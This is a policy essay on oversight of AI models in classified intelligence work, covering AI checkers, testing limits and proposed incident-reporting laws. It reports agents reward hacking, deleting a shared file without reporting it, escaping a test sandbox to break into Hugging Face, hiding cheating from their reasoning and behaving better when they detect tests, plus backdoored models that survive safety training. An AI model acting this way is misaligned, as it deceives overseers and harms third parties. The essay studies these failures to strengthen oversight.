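If Pfaff is right, reviews of finished papers will find the damage late. Edmondson, writing from inside the Office of Naval Intelligence, similarly argues in *Judgment Under tempo* that digital systems which reward speed and easy reading gradually wear down analysts' judgment, and that this rarely appears as an immediate error. A reviewer could see good scores for years while analysts lost the ability to write such papers unaided.

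An agency could test whether a model's draft sways its analysts by having some of them write down their own judgment and probability before they see it. Comparing these with their final judgments and probabilities would show how much the analysts changed their views after reading the draft, and the agency could later check against events whether the changes made them more accurate.

### When AI checks AI

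In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that AI "coworkers" would both help draft key judgments and compare drafts against tradecraft standards, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He added that the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but key judgments are a paper's main conclusions, so drafting them is hard to separate from thinking.

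An automated checker can read every draft, while human reviewers only sample finished papers, and it won't overlook a missing confidence level out of boredom. It would have caught most of the faults in the first Karsovia paragraph before anyone read it.

An AI checker may make the same mistakes as the AI writer. If their mistakes are unrelated, a checker that catches 80 percent of false statements lets 20 out of 100 through. But if 50 of the 100 come from a misconception that both models picked up from similar training data, the checker misses those 50 and catches 40 of the other 50, so 60 get through. The agency would still measure a catch rate of 80 percent if it tested the checker only on errors that the two models don't share.

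A second risk arises if the writer revises each draft until the checker passes it. The passing score then shows mainly that the writer has found wording the checker accepts. The two Karsovia drafts differ in this way.

Using another company's model as the checker should help, though it may have learned from much of the same text. Giving the checker something the writer didn't use would probably help more. The checker could read the original reports without seeing the draft, write its own answer, and send any disagreement to a person. Before relying on a checker, an agency should plant known faults in real papers and count how many the checker finds. It should score missing probabilities separately from citations that don't support their claims, because doing well on the first is little evidence that a checker will do well on the second.

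### The existing rules

ODNI's *ICD 505, Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes intelligence agency staff responsible for any analysis they derive from AI, and says they must be able to challenge and reject what the AI produces. Agencies must audit their systems periodically, list their models in a central registry, and have a process for responding to inaccurate outputs. Where relevant, they must design AI so that analysts using it can comply with ICD 203 and the sourcing directive, ICD 206.

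Several of these duties have exceptions. Recipients must be told when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for instance through a watermark, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. Agencies have to keep outputs traceable to inputs only as far as "practicable". They can waive minimum risk practices if they report the waiver, normally within three days. Most of the directive doesn't apply to free public AI tools that an agency hasn't modified.

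ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, the text of ICD 206, requires finished papers to include citations and descriptions of source quality. In December 2024 ODNI updated ICS 206-01, its standard for citing public and commercial information, to cover AI-generated material. A trainer of open-source analysts told Federal News Network that the standard applies across the agencies. Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces one of the standard's examples, a citation that names the AI platform and gives the full prompt, a request for a report on the history of Beijing.

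Quoting the prompt lets a reader see whether the analyst suggested the answer, but the agency also needs to save the model's output, because running the same prompt again may produce a different one. The standard deals with public and commercial information, so it fits poorly when a model summarizes secret cables.

According to Pangea Research, the standard treats an AI tool as a source. Pangea compares a model's training data to a human source's access, and the model's accuracy rate to the source's reliability. The comparison encourages analysts to ask useful questions, but it could also lead to double counting. If an analyst cites a news article and a chatbot that drew on the same article, a reader will count one source as two. American analysts made the same mistake with human sources on Iraq.

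### Should ODNI rewrite ICD 203?

McMahon wants to add a passage requiring analysts who use generative AI to rely on their independent judgment and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The requirement would make clear who is accountable for a paper, but it would be hard to enforce because an analyst who has absorbed a model's reasoning can explain it fluently and may believe it is her own. As McMahon acknowledges, an analyst may also not know that AI processed the information before it reached her.

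Others want larger changes. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief proposes that the standards cover prompts, the choice of model and its input data, and that agencies build the standards into their AI tools. It also points out that AI could quickly test many competing explanations, which analysts often skip because it takes so long. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former CIA analyst, argues for rethinking the craft and warns that the agencies could become obsolete before they notice.

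The case for keeping the standards is that they describe what a reader needs, which doesn't depend on who or what wrote the paper. A customer deciding whether to reroute ships around Selm needs to know how good the sources are and what else the concrete might be for. McMahon also notes that the first tradecraft standard already requires analysts to describe their "methodologies", which could include AI. Detailed rules about prompts may go out of date quickly, and a Cipher Brief article that favors reform warns that tradecraft can already turn into a bureaucratic performance. Adding more boxes to fill in would make that worse, particularly when a model can fill them in.

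The nine standards can therefore stay mostly as they are, but reviewers need more than the finished paper to apply them. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, another article in The Cipher Brief, observes that the alternatives and doubts an analyst considered usually aren't passed on with the document, and proposes an auditable log of the work. The software should record that log automatically, since a model asked afterward to describe its research could invent the description too. In the Karsovia case, a reviewer with a list of the files the model had opened could see at once that it included reports 114 and 127 but not 131.

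## Can testing and investigation catch a misaligned model in classified use?

A log of the files a model opened would expose the invented report in the Karsovia case, but it would not show whether the model had made an isolated mistake or was misaligned and likely to do the same in other papers. An agency can look for misalignment by testing the model before using it and by investigating when something goes wrong.

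### Investigating a model instead of an analyst

Investigators can run experiments on a model that they can't run on an analyst. The WMD Commission had to rely on people's conflicting memories of who had warned whom about Curveball. If an agency has saved the model, the prompt and the files, investigators can put the same question to a copy a thousand times. They can then remove report 127, or the instruction to cite several sources, and see whether the invented report disappears from the answers.

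The method fails if the agency has not kept the exact version of the model. Developers replace their models often, and Hegseth wants the newest ones within 30 days of release. If an inquiry is as slow as the one into the Minab strike, every office could have stopped using the model by the time the report is finished.

A model's faults also affect more work than a single analyst's. If three analysts each have a 10 percent chance of misreading a cable, and their errors are independent, all three will misread it about once in 1,000 times. If all three rely on one model with the same error rate, they could all misread it one time in ten, and their agreement would look like confirmation. But one correction to the model would reach every office at once, while correcting a habit among analysts takes years of training.

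Faults can spread between AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents saw that a teammate had cheated and that the work had been accepted, 94 percent of them cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still did. The habit carried over to a new problem. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record.

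This complicates lessons-learned programs, which circulate accounts of past errors. An agent that can read a detailed account of a cheat might learn to do the same. Vaid's agents saw their teammates' submissions, not incident reports, so reports might have a weaker effect. Still, an agency could easily keep the details where only people can read them.

### How often models cheat

The best-measured kind of misalignment is reward hacking, in which an agent cheats by getting credit for a task without doing it as intended. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space on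 a shared system deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four models with public weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
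| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, so small gaps in the table mean little. The large gaps are real and appear even between models from the same company, so an agency can't judge a model by its maker. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself but also sells private evaluations to developers.

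Harder tasks seem to produce more cheating. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found cheating in at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more, according to a summary of its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking exercises with set rules, and every model it checked sometimes tried to break them. A setup error made one exercise impossible, and the model working on it went far enough to trigger a security alert at the institute. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear link between models' ability and their cheating rates, which suggests that training methods matter a lot.

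The measured rate of cheating also depends on how carefully someone looks. NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed old test records and found cheating in 0.3 percent of the logs from one set of hacking exercises. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks, audited every run, and found that 37.1 percent of the passes involved cheating. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second covers only passes and the models were different. But NIST had warned that its review tool could miss cases, and an agency that relied on the lower figure would have thought the problem negligible.

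In Kouremetis's tests, the strictest instructions not to cheat reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning than without one.

Commissions of inquiry learn a lot by interviewing people, but interviewing a model is less useful. When AISI asked models afterward whether they had done anything suspicious, their answers did not reliably disclose cheating, and called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Records of what the models did are better evidence. None of the agents in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* had effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. However, the collection could hardly include an agent that had hidden all evidence of its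 actions, because nobody would have known to add it.

All these figures come from unclassified tests, mostly of computing tasks. Such tasks usually have a right answer, so a tester can check whether the agent solved them. An assessment of a foreign navy's plans may be impossible to check for years, so a model that has learned to make its work look rigorous could go undetected for much longer.

### What a clean test proves

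Suppose an agency gives a model 300 test tasks and finds no misbehavior. If the true rate of misbehavior is *p*, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a rate of 1 percent, that chance is about 4.9 percent. The agency can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 1 percent. At that confidence level, *n* clean tests support an upper limit of about 3/*n*.

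Even a fault rate just under 1 percent would produce many faults in a heavily used system. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the evaluation company Apollo Research, reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's site for unclassified work, has had more than 1.3 million users. If each of them made one request a day, that rate would mean nearly 13,000 faults a day. The agency would need about 30,000 tests with no faults to support a claim that the rate is below one in 10,000.

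The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the work, but some faults appear only under particular conditions. CNAS describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers deliberately built models that behaved well until a certain cue appeared. The models passed standard safety tests, and the hidden behavior survived further safety training. Expanding a test set from 300 tasks to 30,000 would not reveal such behavior unless some of the tasks included the cue.

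An agency's use of a model is likely to differ from the developer's tests. War produces unfamiliar situations, and adversaries try to create more of them. CNAS also points out that developers mostly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while agencies sometimes need them to withhold information or help deceive an enemy. A tester would therefore have to decide which deceptions count as faults. Researchers have done little work on whether a military setting makes models misbehave more.

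### When a model knows it is being tested

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, can bias the results even if the tasks are well chosen. According to CNAS, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80 percent of the time in some of Anthropic's misalignment tests, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.

A model might notice a test and behave the same way regardless, so these figures alone don't prove that the results were wrong. But when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the parts of Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognizing tests, the model misbehaved more often. This is fairly strong evidence that recognizing tests was improving its scores, although Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025 and the effect may differ in newer models.

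A model that recognizes tests can be far more likely to pass them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of real tasks. If it can't recognize tests, it has about a one in five million chance of passing 300 in a row. If it recognizes 99 percent of them and behaves perfectly in those, it has an 86 percent chance. The agency would then report a fault rate below 1 percent when the real rate was 5 percent.

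Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Researchers have seen more severe misbehavior in contrived experiments than in ordinary use, and some critics think the experiments practically prompt models to misbehave. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack surrounding computer systems during one hacking test could fall more than 100-fold when it added the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. An agency therefore has to test the whole system it plans to use. Good results for a company's public chatbot are weak evidence of how the same model will behave with different instructions on a classified network.

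Agencies own the real files, which gives them an advantage over developers. They could slip test tasks with known answers into a model's daily work, using genuine cables and the usual software, and withhold the resulting drafts from customers. The model would have few clues that these were tests. Apollo Research has also called for giving evaluators "white-box" access, which lets them examine what happens inside a model as well as what it writes. Anthropic's experiment on Sonnet 4.5 needed this access, so an agency that only sends questions to a company's model could not repeat it.

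CNAS recommends another kind of exercise that avoids the problem. A team of people plays the part of a misaligned model, so the agency doesn't have to wait for the model itself to misbehave. They get the access the model would have, such as email or a code library, and try to cause harm without setting off an alarm. The exercise shows whether anyone would notice if the model misbehaved, but not how likely it is to misbehave.

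### Who noticed the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, several OpenAI models taking a hacking test got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
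| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI's security staff open an incident. They repair the affected system, and testing resumes |
| July 11 | Agents get into Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a break-in |
| July 19 | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity involving its own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects that activity to the break-in |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public that its models were responsible |
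| August 26 | OpenAI and outside researchers publish their reports |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That may be accurate about the alert on July 19, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement and eight days after the agents got in.

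OpenAI had missed an earlier chance. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, although another team had seen signs of it in late May. Similarly, the 2019 note about the Minab school never reached the commanders who needed it.

OpenAI had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but was not running it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the software using what it learned from this incident, so a fairer test would use an incident the developers had not studied. AISI's finding that models often leave cheating out of their reasoning is another reason for caution.

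Public pressure helped get the details released. Within days, industry figures were calling for more information, and OpenAI promised a technical report (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). About five weeks after its first statement, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and the research group Redwood Research published another 91 pages (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The Pentagon had still not published its Minab report after almost nine months.

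On a classified network, the victim of an incident would probably be another government office. It could complain to its superiors but not to the press, and no executives at a rival company would demand answers. Even in unclassified settings, incidents inside a company's own systems can stay hidden because no third party is harmed, according to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, cited in CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026).

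Secrecy also removes the warnings that ordinary users post in public. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. The reports are unverified, and an AI model sorted them into categories, but a developer can still search them for patterns. A Pentagon analyst whose agent deletes a classified file can't report it publicly.

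### What a developer can see on a classified network

OpenAI could investigate the July incident because it had the models, their training records and the logs of what they did. A developer may have much less to work with when its model runs on a classified network. In its lawsuit against the Pentagon, Anthropic told the court in March 2026 that it could not see what military users typed into Claude, and that it could not change the model or switch it off during an operation. By contrast, when OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement in February, it said its models would run only in the cloud, with safety software that it controlled, and that OpenAI staff with security clearances would be involved.

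Both companies had reason to describe their access as they did. Anthropic was answering the charge that it might sabotage military systems, so stressing how little it could do served its interest. It helped OpenAI to emphasize the control it kept, because it was defending an unpopular contract. Outsiders can't learn from either statement how much of a classified conversation the company's staff can read, or whether those staff may describe a fault to colleagues who lack clearances.

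The evidence for an inquiry is therefore likely to be split between the agency, which has the prompts, files and results, and the developer, which knows how it trained the model. OpenAI needed both kinds of evidence to explain the July incident. The logs showed what the agents had done, and the training records showed that similar cheating had been increasing during a training run that helped produce the main model. If the agency and the developer don't share what they have, the agency might find a fault without ever learning its cause, and the developer might never hear about it.

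Pistillo and colleagues argue in a memo that the government should treat AI models as potential insider threats. Agencies already monitor what people do on classified networks and keep reviewing whether they should have access, but most of the rules define an insider as a person. Extending the rules to models would make someone clearly responsible for monitoring them. Pistillo and colleagues go too far in calling the risks "functionally indistinguishable" from those posed by people, since an agency can run a thousand copies of a model to measure how often it leaks information, but can't do this with an employee. They also acknowledge that misbehavior in experiments does not prove that models will act the same way in use.

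### Who should do the checking?

Congress has begun to require some testing. According to CNAS's summary of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, section 1533 requires the Defense Department to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, and section 1535 creates a senior committee on policy for advanced AI. Section 6603 requires the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before they buy them, including commercial models for classified use.

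These are sensible steps, but as CNAS describes them, the organizations that want the models would still control the tests. For the same reason, the WMD Commission objected to agencies evaluating their own work. An agency also can't learn much from pre-purchase tests about a version that arrives six months later, so it would need to repeat the tests after every significant update.

On December 3, 2026, the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported. The agreement is part of a voluntary accord the companies signed with President Trump in September. If the companies choose their own auditors, they could pick people who are unlikely to find much, which is the opposite of the danger with Team B, whose sponsors picked known critics. The auditors would also need clearances and the government's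 permission to see how the models behave in classified work.

A classified review could learn from the strengths and weaknesses of the outside review of the July incident. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Team B had twelve weeks and thought that was too short. OpenAI could redact the report, but the researchers stated that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Any classified review could include such a statement as a simple safeguard. The researchers studied the agents' behavior, mostly between July 7 and 13, so the explanation of why the signs in May did not lead to action comes mainly from OpenAI. METR now wants independent researchers to carry out or review investigations of the most serious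 incidents across the industry, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

As Team B showed, reviewers also need a question with a checkable answer. They could measure what share of 200 staged attempts at misbehavior the agency's monitors catch, rather than ask whether a model is trustworthy. An agency could have one team try to make the model fail and another try to show it is fit for use, then release both sets of results to everyone cleared to read them.

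Government evaluators could do some of this work if they had the staff. CNAS puts the annual budget of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main federal office for testing advanced models, at about $10 million, compared with roughly $88 million for Britain's AISI.

CNAS also advises agencies to buy from at least two independent developers, so that one company's mistake does not affect everything and one model can check another. The Pentagon's agreements with eight companies could make this possible. But AISI found attempted cheating in every model it checked, so a second supplier may not protect against a shared fault. Each extra model also needs its own tests. Buying several models helps most if different offices use different ones, or if an agency regularly compares their answers to the same question.

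### Do the checks take too long?

Hegseth's argument for speed applies to all of this. An enemy will not wait for 30,000 clean tests, and a year-old model may be much worse than an adversary's. AISI acknowledges that checking for cheating slows its evaluations, but says that cheating can, in the worst case, invalidate the results, and that it significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

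An agency can test a model quickly by running many copies at once, but reading the results takes longer. If a person spends ten minutes on each of 30,000 records, the work takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years for one full-time reviewer. Software can pick out suspicious records, as it does at AISI, but someone has to measure how many it misses.

Some of the most useful checks don't delay a model's introduction because they can happen while people are using it. These include saving logs, keeping a copy of each version and monitoring the model at work. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A military headquarters might not be able to accept that rule during an air-defense battle, but it could accept it for a model that drafts reports or sorts old target records. Commanders would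 have to decide in advance which uses they could pause.

Skipping the checks can also cause delays. After the July incident, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models and moved staff to security and safety work. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

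## What would incident reporting for classified AI have to do?

Logs and monitors can reveal a fault in a model, but the discovery is of little use until it reaches someone who can act on it. The note about the school at Minab never reached the commanders, and what one OpenAI team saw in May 2026 never reached the leaders who handled the first incident in July. An incident reporting system sends such observations to one place and makes somebody responsible for following them up. Several organizations already run one wholly or partly out of public view.

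### Near misses in aviation

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, took over collecting the reports. Its analysts read each one, remove the names and alert the FAA to urgent hazards. They also publish many of the reports in a database that anyone can search. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the event involved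 an accident or a crime. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

Because pilots choose whether to report, the number of reports doesn't show how often something happens. NASA also can't make the FAA act. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Pilots had been reporting close calls with helicopters there for years. After the crash, federal investigators did a calculation that the FAA could have done before it. They examined records of 944,179 airline takeoffs and landings at the airport since October 2021 and found 85 cases, or about one in 11,000, in which a helicopter and an airliner had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

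### The Navy's submarine safety program

The submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a test dive on April 10, 1963, with 129 men aboard. Navy investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room. During the submarine's last overhaul, the shipyard had tested 145 of its brazed joints and found about 14 percent of them below standard, but did not test the rest. *Thresher* had about 3,000 such joints, so if the tested ones were typical, more than 400 were below standard.

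The Navy responded with the SUBSAFE program. It covers only the parts that keep water out and the systems a crew needs to surface after a flood. The Navy won't certify a submarine without "objective quality evidence" for these, such as a recorded measurement that somebody else can check. The manager responsible for cost and schedule can't overrule the engineers who set the technical requirements, and a separate safety office audits the shipyards and the finished submarines.

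From 1915 to 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. It has lost one since, USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men after the Navy postponed its full SUBSAFE work to get it back into service. Nobody has established why *Scorpion* sank, and submarines have improved in other ways since 1963, so SUBSAFE may not account for all of the improvement. But the improvement is large and has lasted six decades.

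Outsiders see little of this program. The auditors mostly work for the Navy, which released much of its *Thresher* inquiry only after a retired submarine captain sued for it in 2019.

The auditors also missed a fraud that lasted from 1985 to 2017. Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified test results for more than 240 batches of submarine steel. The paperwork showed passing results, and nobody caught the fraud until a colleague in her laboratory noticed altered test cards. The Navy could have caught it earlier by retesting some of the steel itself. An agency takes a similar risk when it accepts a developer's word that a model is fixed.

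### The NSA and its court

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, is the closest comparison with classified AI because its work and mistakes are secret. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose proceedings are also mostly secret, approves some of the agency's surveillance and requires the government to report violations of the court's orders. NSA staff report violations to the agency's compliance office, and Justice Department lawyers notify the court.

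An internal NSA audit counted 2,776 violations of privacy rules at the agency's headquarters and nearby offices in the year to March 2012. Most were unintentional, and many involved surveillance outside the authority of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The public knows the figure because Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the audit.

Unlike NASA, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can stop the activity it oversees. In January 2009 the government admitted that the NSA had been checking Americans' phone records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the court's standard of suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that a critical part of the privacy rules had "never functioned effectively". For about six months, the court generally required the NSA to get its permission before each search of the records.

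But the violations had lasted more than two and a half years, during which the NSA repeatedly gave the court an inaccurate description of the list. The court had no investigators of its own, and Walton told *The Washington Post* in 2013 that it was "forced to rely upon the accuracy" of what the government provided. The problem recurred in 2016, when a judge accused the NSA of an institutional "lack of candor" for failing to mention at a hearing its own reviews of improper searches.

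### Section 1501, clause by clause

No federal program comprehensively monitors AI incidents, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The House Armed Services Committee's draft *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create one for the Defense Department in Section 1501 and direct the department to borrow from existing safety reporting programs.

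**What counts.** An AI incident is an event in which an AI system does at least one of four things:

- It causes unintended operational, safety or security harm.
- It operates outside approved safety, legal or mission limits.
- It materially degrades performance or reliability, either in real use or in realistic conditions.
- It behaves in a way that could foreseeably have led to significant harm.

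The fourth part covers near misses. People can report an event without first deciding whether the system was unreliable or misaligned, which is sensible because one event rarely shows which. The definition is less clear about a system that passes on a human mistake, as Maven may have done with the outdated Minab record. The department would also collect reports of vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses or "systemic issues" that could cause trouble later.

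**Logs and model information.** The program must include a way to get "timely access" to logs, system data and information about the model. But section 1501 does not require anyone to keep those records or specify what a developer has to hand over. Section 1512 of the draft calls for a registry of each system's version history. Investigators could use it to find out which version an analyst had used, but they would still need a saved copy of that version to experiment on.

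Under the draft, a designated official would sort reports into three levels, by whether they need a response across the whole department, within one program or only locally. For the first two levels, the official would coordinate whatever measures the Secretary considers appropriate, such as retesting or limits on use. The draft prescribes no response to local cases.

Only a department-wide case requires a written corrective plan. Before operational use continues, someone must validate that any fixes in the plan "have been implemented". This clause could take a faulty model out of service. However, a model can still misbehave after a fix, and the clause requires proof only that somebody made the fix, whereas SUBSAFE would require a test result.

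The official who chooses the level therefore also decides whether the strictest rule applies. The draft specifies only "an appropriate official". Section 1512 makes the department's chief AI officer responsible for getting new models into use within 30 days of public release. If that officer also chose the levels for incident reports, every department-wide case would slow down the officer's own work. The Navy separates the two jobs for this reason.

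**Protection for reporters.** Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could report in good faith through a protected channel. The department could not punish them "on the basis of that report alone". Wiley's lawyers point out that this may protect contractors less than they hope, since a manager could cite another reason for punishing them. NASA protects pilots better by removing their names from their reports. That is harder in classified work, where a report about one secret program may identify its author as one of six people with access.

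From 2027 to 2031 the department would send the congressional defense committees an annual report giving the number of incident reports at each level, the main trends and the corrective action taken. It would be unclassified, with an optional classified annex, so the public could see some figures, which is more than ODNI offers about its reviews of finished intelligence. But the draft does not require the department to report how often people used each system, so readers could not calculate an error rate. It also gives no outside body the right to inspect the original reports, so Congress would depend on the Pentagon's account about as much as the surveillance court depended on the NSA's.

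Congress has not yet passed the act. The version the House committee approved in June kept the reporting program, according to MeriTalk. The full House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran, according to Lee's (2026) *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. In the Senate, most of the subcommittee drafting sessions were closed to the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The Senate bill then failed to reach the floor in a 50–46 vote, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *POGO’s FY27 NDAA Recommendations, Revisited*.

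On December 3, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step toward attaching the defense act to a year-end spending package. He said the text might come out that weekend (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Until it does, the public can't know whether negotiators kept section 1501.

### An analyst reports a faulty summary

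Suppose an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency is studying Karsovia, the invented country from earlier that may be building a missile base at Selm. She asks a model, "Why is Karsovia moving missiles to Selm?" and gives it 40 reports to summarize. Three of them describe refrigeration equipment arriving at the port, which would suit a fish-processing plant, but the model leaves out all three. The analyst happens to have read one of them that morning, so she notices the gap and corrects the summary.

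The first obstacle is that her own problem is now solved, she has a deadline, and a report would mainly help other people. Suppose the model drops contrary evidence from one in 200 summaries, and analysts across the department ask for 10,000 summaries a month. That makes 50 faulty summaries. If analysts notice one in five and report one in ten of those, the designated official receives one report that month.

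She may also doubt that the event qualifies. It caused no harm because she caught it, and it broke no approved limit unless somebody had written a rule about contrary evidence. One bad summary may not "materially" degrade anything. The near-miss clause fits best, since a commander might have bombed the port, but she has to imagine that chain of events herself. She could call it a vulnerability instead, but only if she suspected a systemic issue from one example. The analytic ombuds could hear a complaint about poor tradecraft but couldn't order a change to the model.

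If she does report it, the official sees one incomplete summary that an analyst has already fixed, and will probably mark the case as local, after which the draft requires nothing more. The official is supposed to look for trends, but similar reports may sit in compartments that the official's staff can't open. A rule could help, such as one that automatically moves a case up a level after three similar reports about one model.

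If the case does move up, investigators will need her question, the 40 reports, the summary and the same version of the model. With all of these, they can learn a lot in an afternoon. They could run the request 1,000 times, shuffling the reports each time. If the model always drops whatever comes last, it probably has trouble with long inputs. If it drops the refrigeration reports wherever they appear, the investigators could change the question to "Why is Karsovia building a fish plant at Selm?" If the model then omits the missile reports instead, it is leaving out evidence that conflicts with what the question assumes. The developer might recognize this as a result of training on users' ratings, but only if someone with the right clearance is allowed to describe the fault to the developer.

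The fix could also stall after the department adds an instruction to include contrary evidence and correctly certifies that it is in place. To find out whether the instruction works, testers would have to hide contrary reports in a few hundred new requests and count how many the model omits.

The draft does not require anyone to find the other summaries. If the fault had occurred at the same rate for a year, about 600 summaries would have left out contrary evidence, and some would have influenced finished papers that customers still rely on. Curveball's reports similarly stayed in circulation after people began to doubt him. A log of which papers used which model would let the agency warn those customers.

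The CIA might be using the same model, but section 1501 would not cover the agency because it is not part of the Defense Department. CIA analysts would learn of the fault only if somebody chose to tell them.

### Reports from the developers

Section 1501 mainly collects what the military notices, but two other bills would collect what AI companies notice. One, proposed by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would set rules for the Pentagon's large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The other, Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would apply to developers whose models could seriously threaten national security or public safety.

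| | Section 1501 | Banks–Gillibrand bill | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Defense Department staff and contractors, though the draft is vague about who must | Companies with AI deals of $100 million or more | Developers that the Commerce Secretary designates |
| What they report | Harm, breached limits, poor performance and near misses | Security incidents, model vulnerabilities and worrying behavior | Evasion of oversight, deception, theft of models, dangerous capabilities and near misses |
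| Deadline | "Prompt" | 72 hours for incidents such as theft of a model, seven days for material faults | Seven days, or sooner if the danger is imminent |
| Recipient | A Pentagon official | The Defense Department | The Commerce Department |

The Banks–Gillibrand bill would also make contractors certify every 90 days that the information they have given the Pentagon is still accurate and complete. Its seven-day deadline runs from when a company discovers that a problem is material, so a company could gain time by taking longer to decide whether it is.

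The AI Incident Reporting Act covers misalignment more directly than section 1501, because it names behavior such as deceiving operators and resisting shutdown. It excludes behavior that appears only because a test was designed to provoke it, unless the behavior suggests the model would do the same in real use. Its well-drafted near-miss clause requires developers to report a serious danger that failed to materialize only through luck, for instance because a user lacked the skill to exploit it. The government could not use a report against the company that filed it, but could still act on evidence it obtained independently. Penalties for breaking the reporting rules run up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation is a separate offense.

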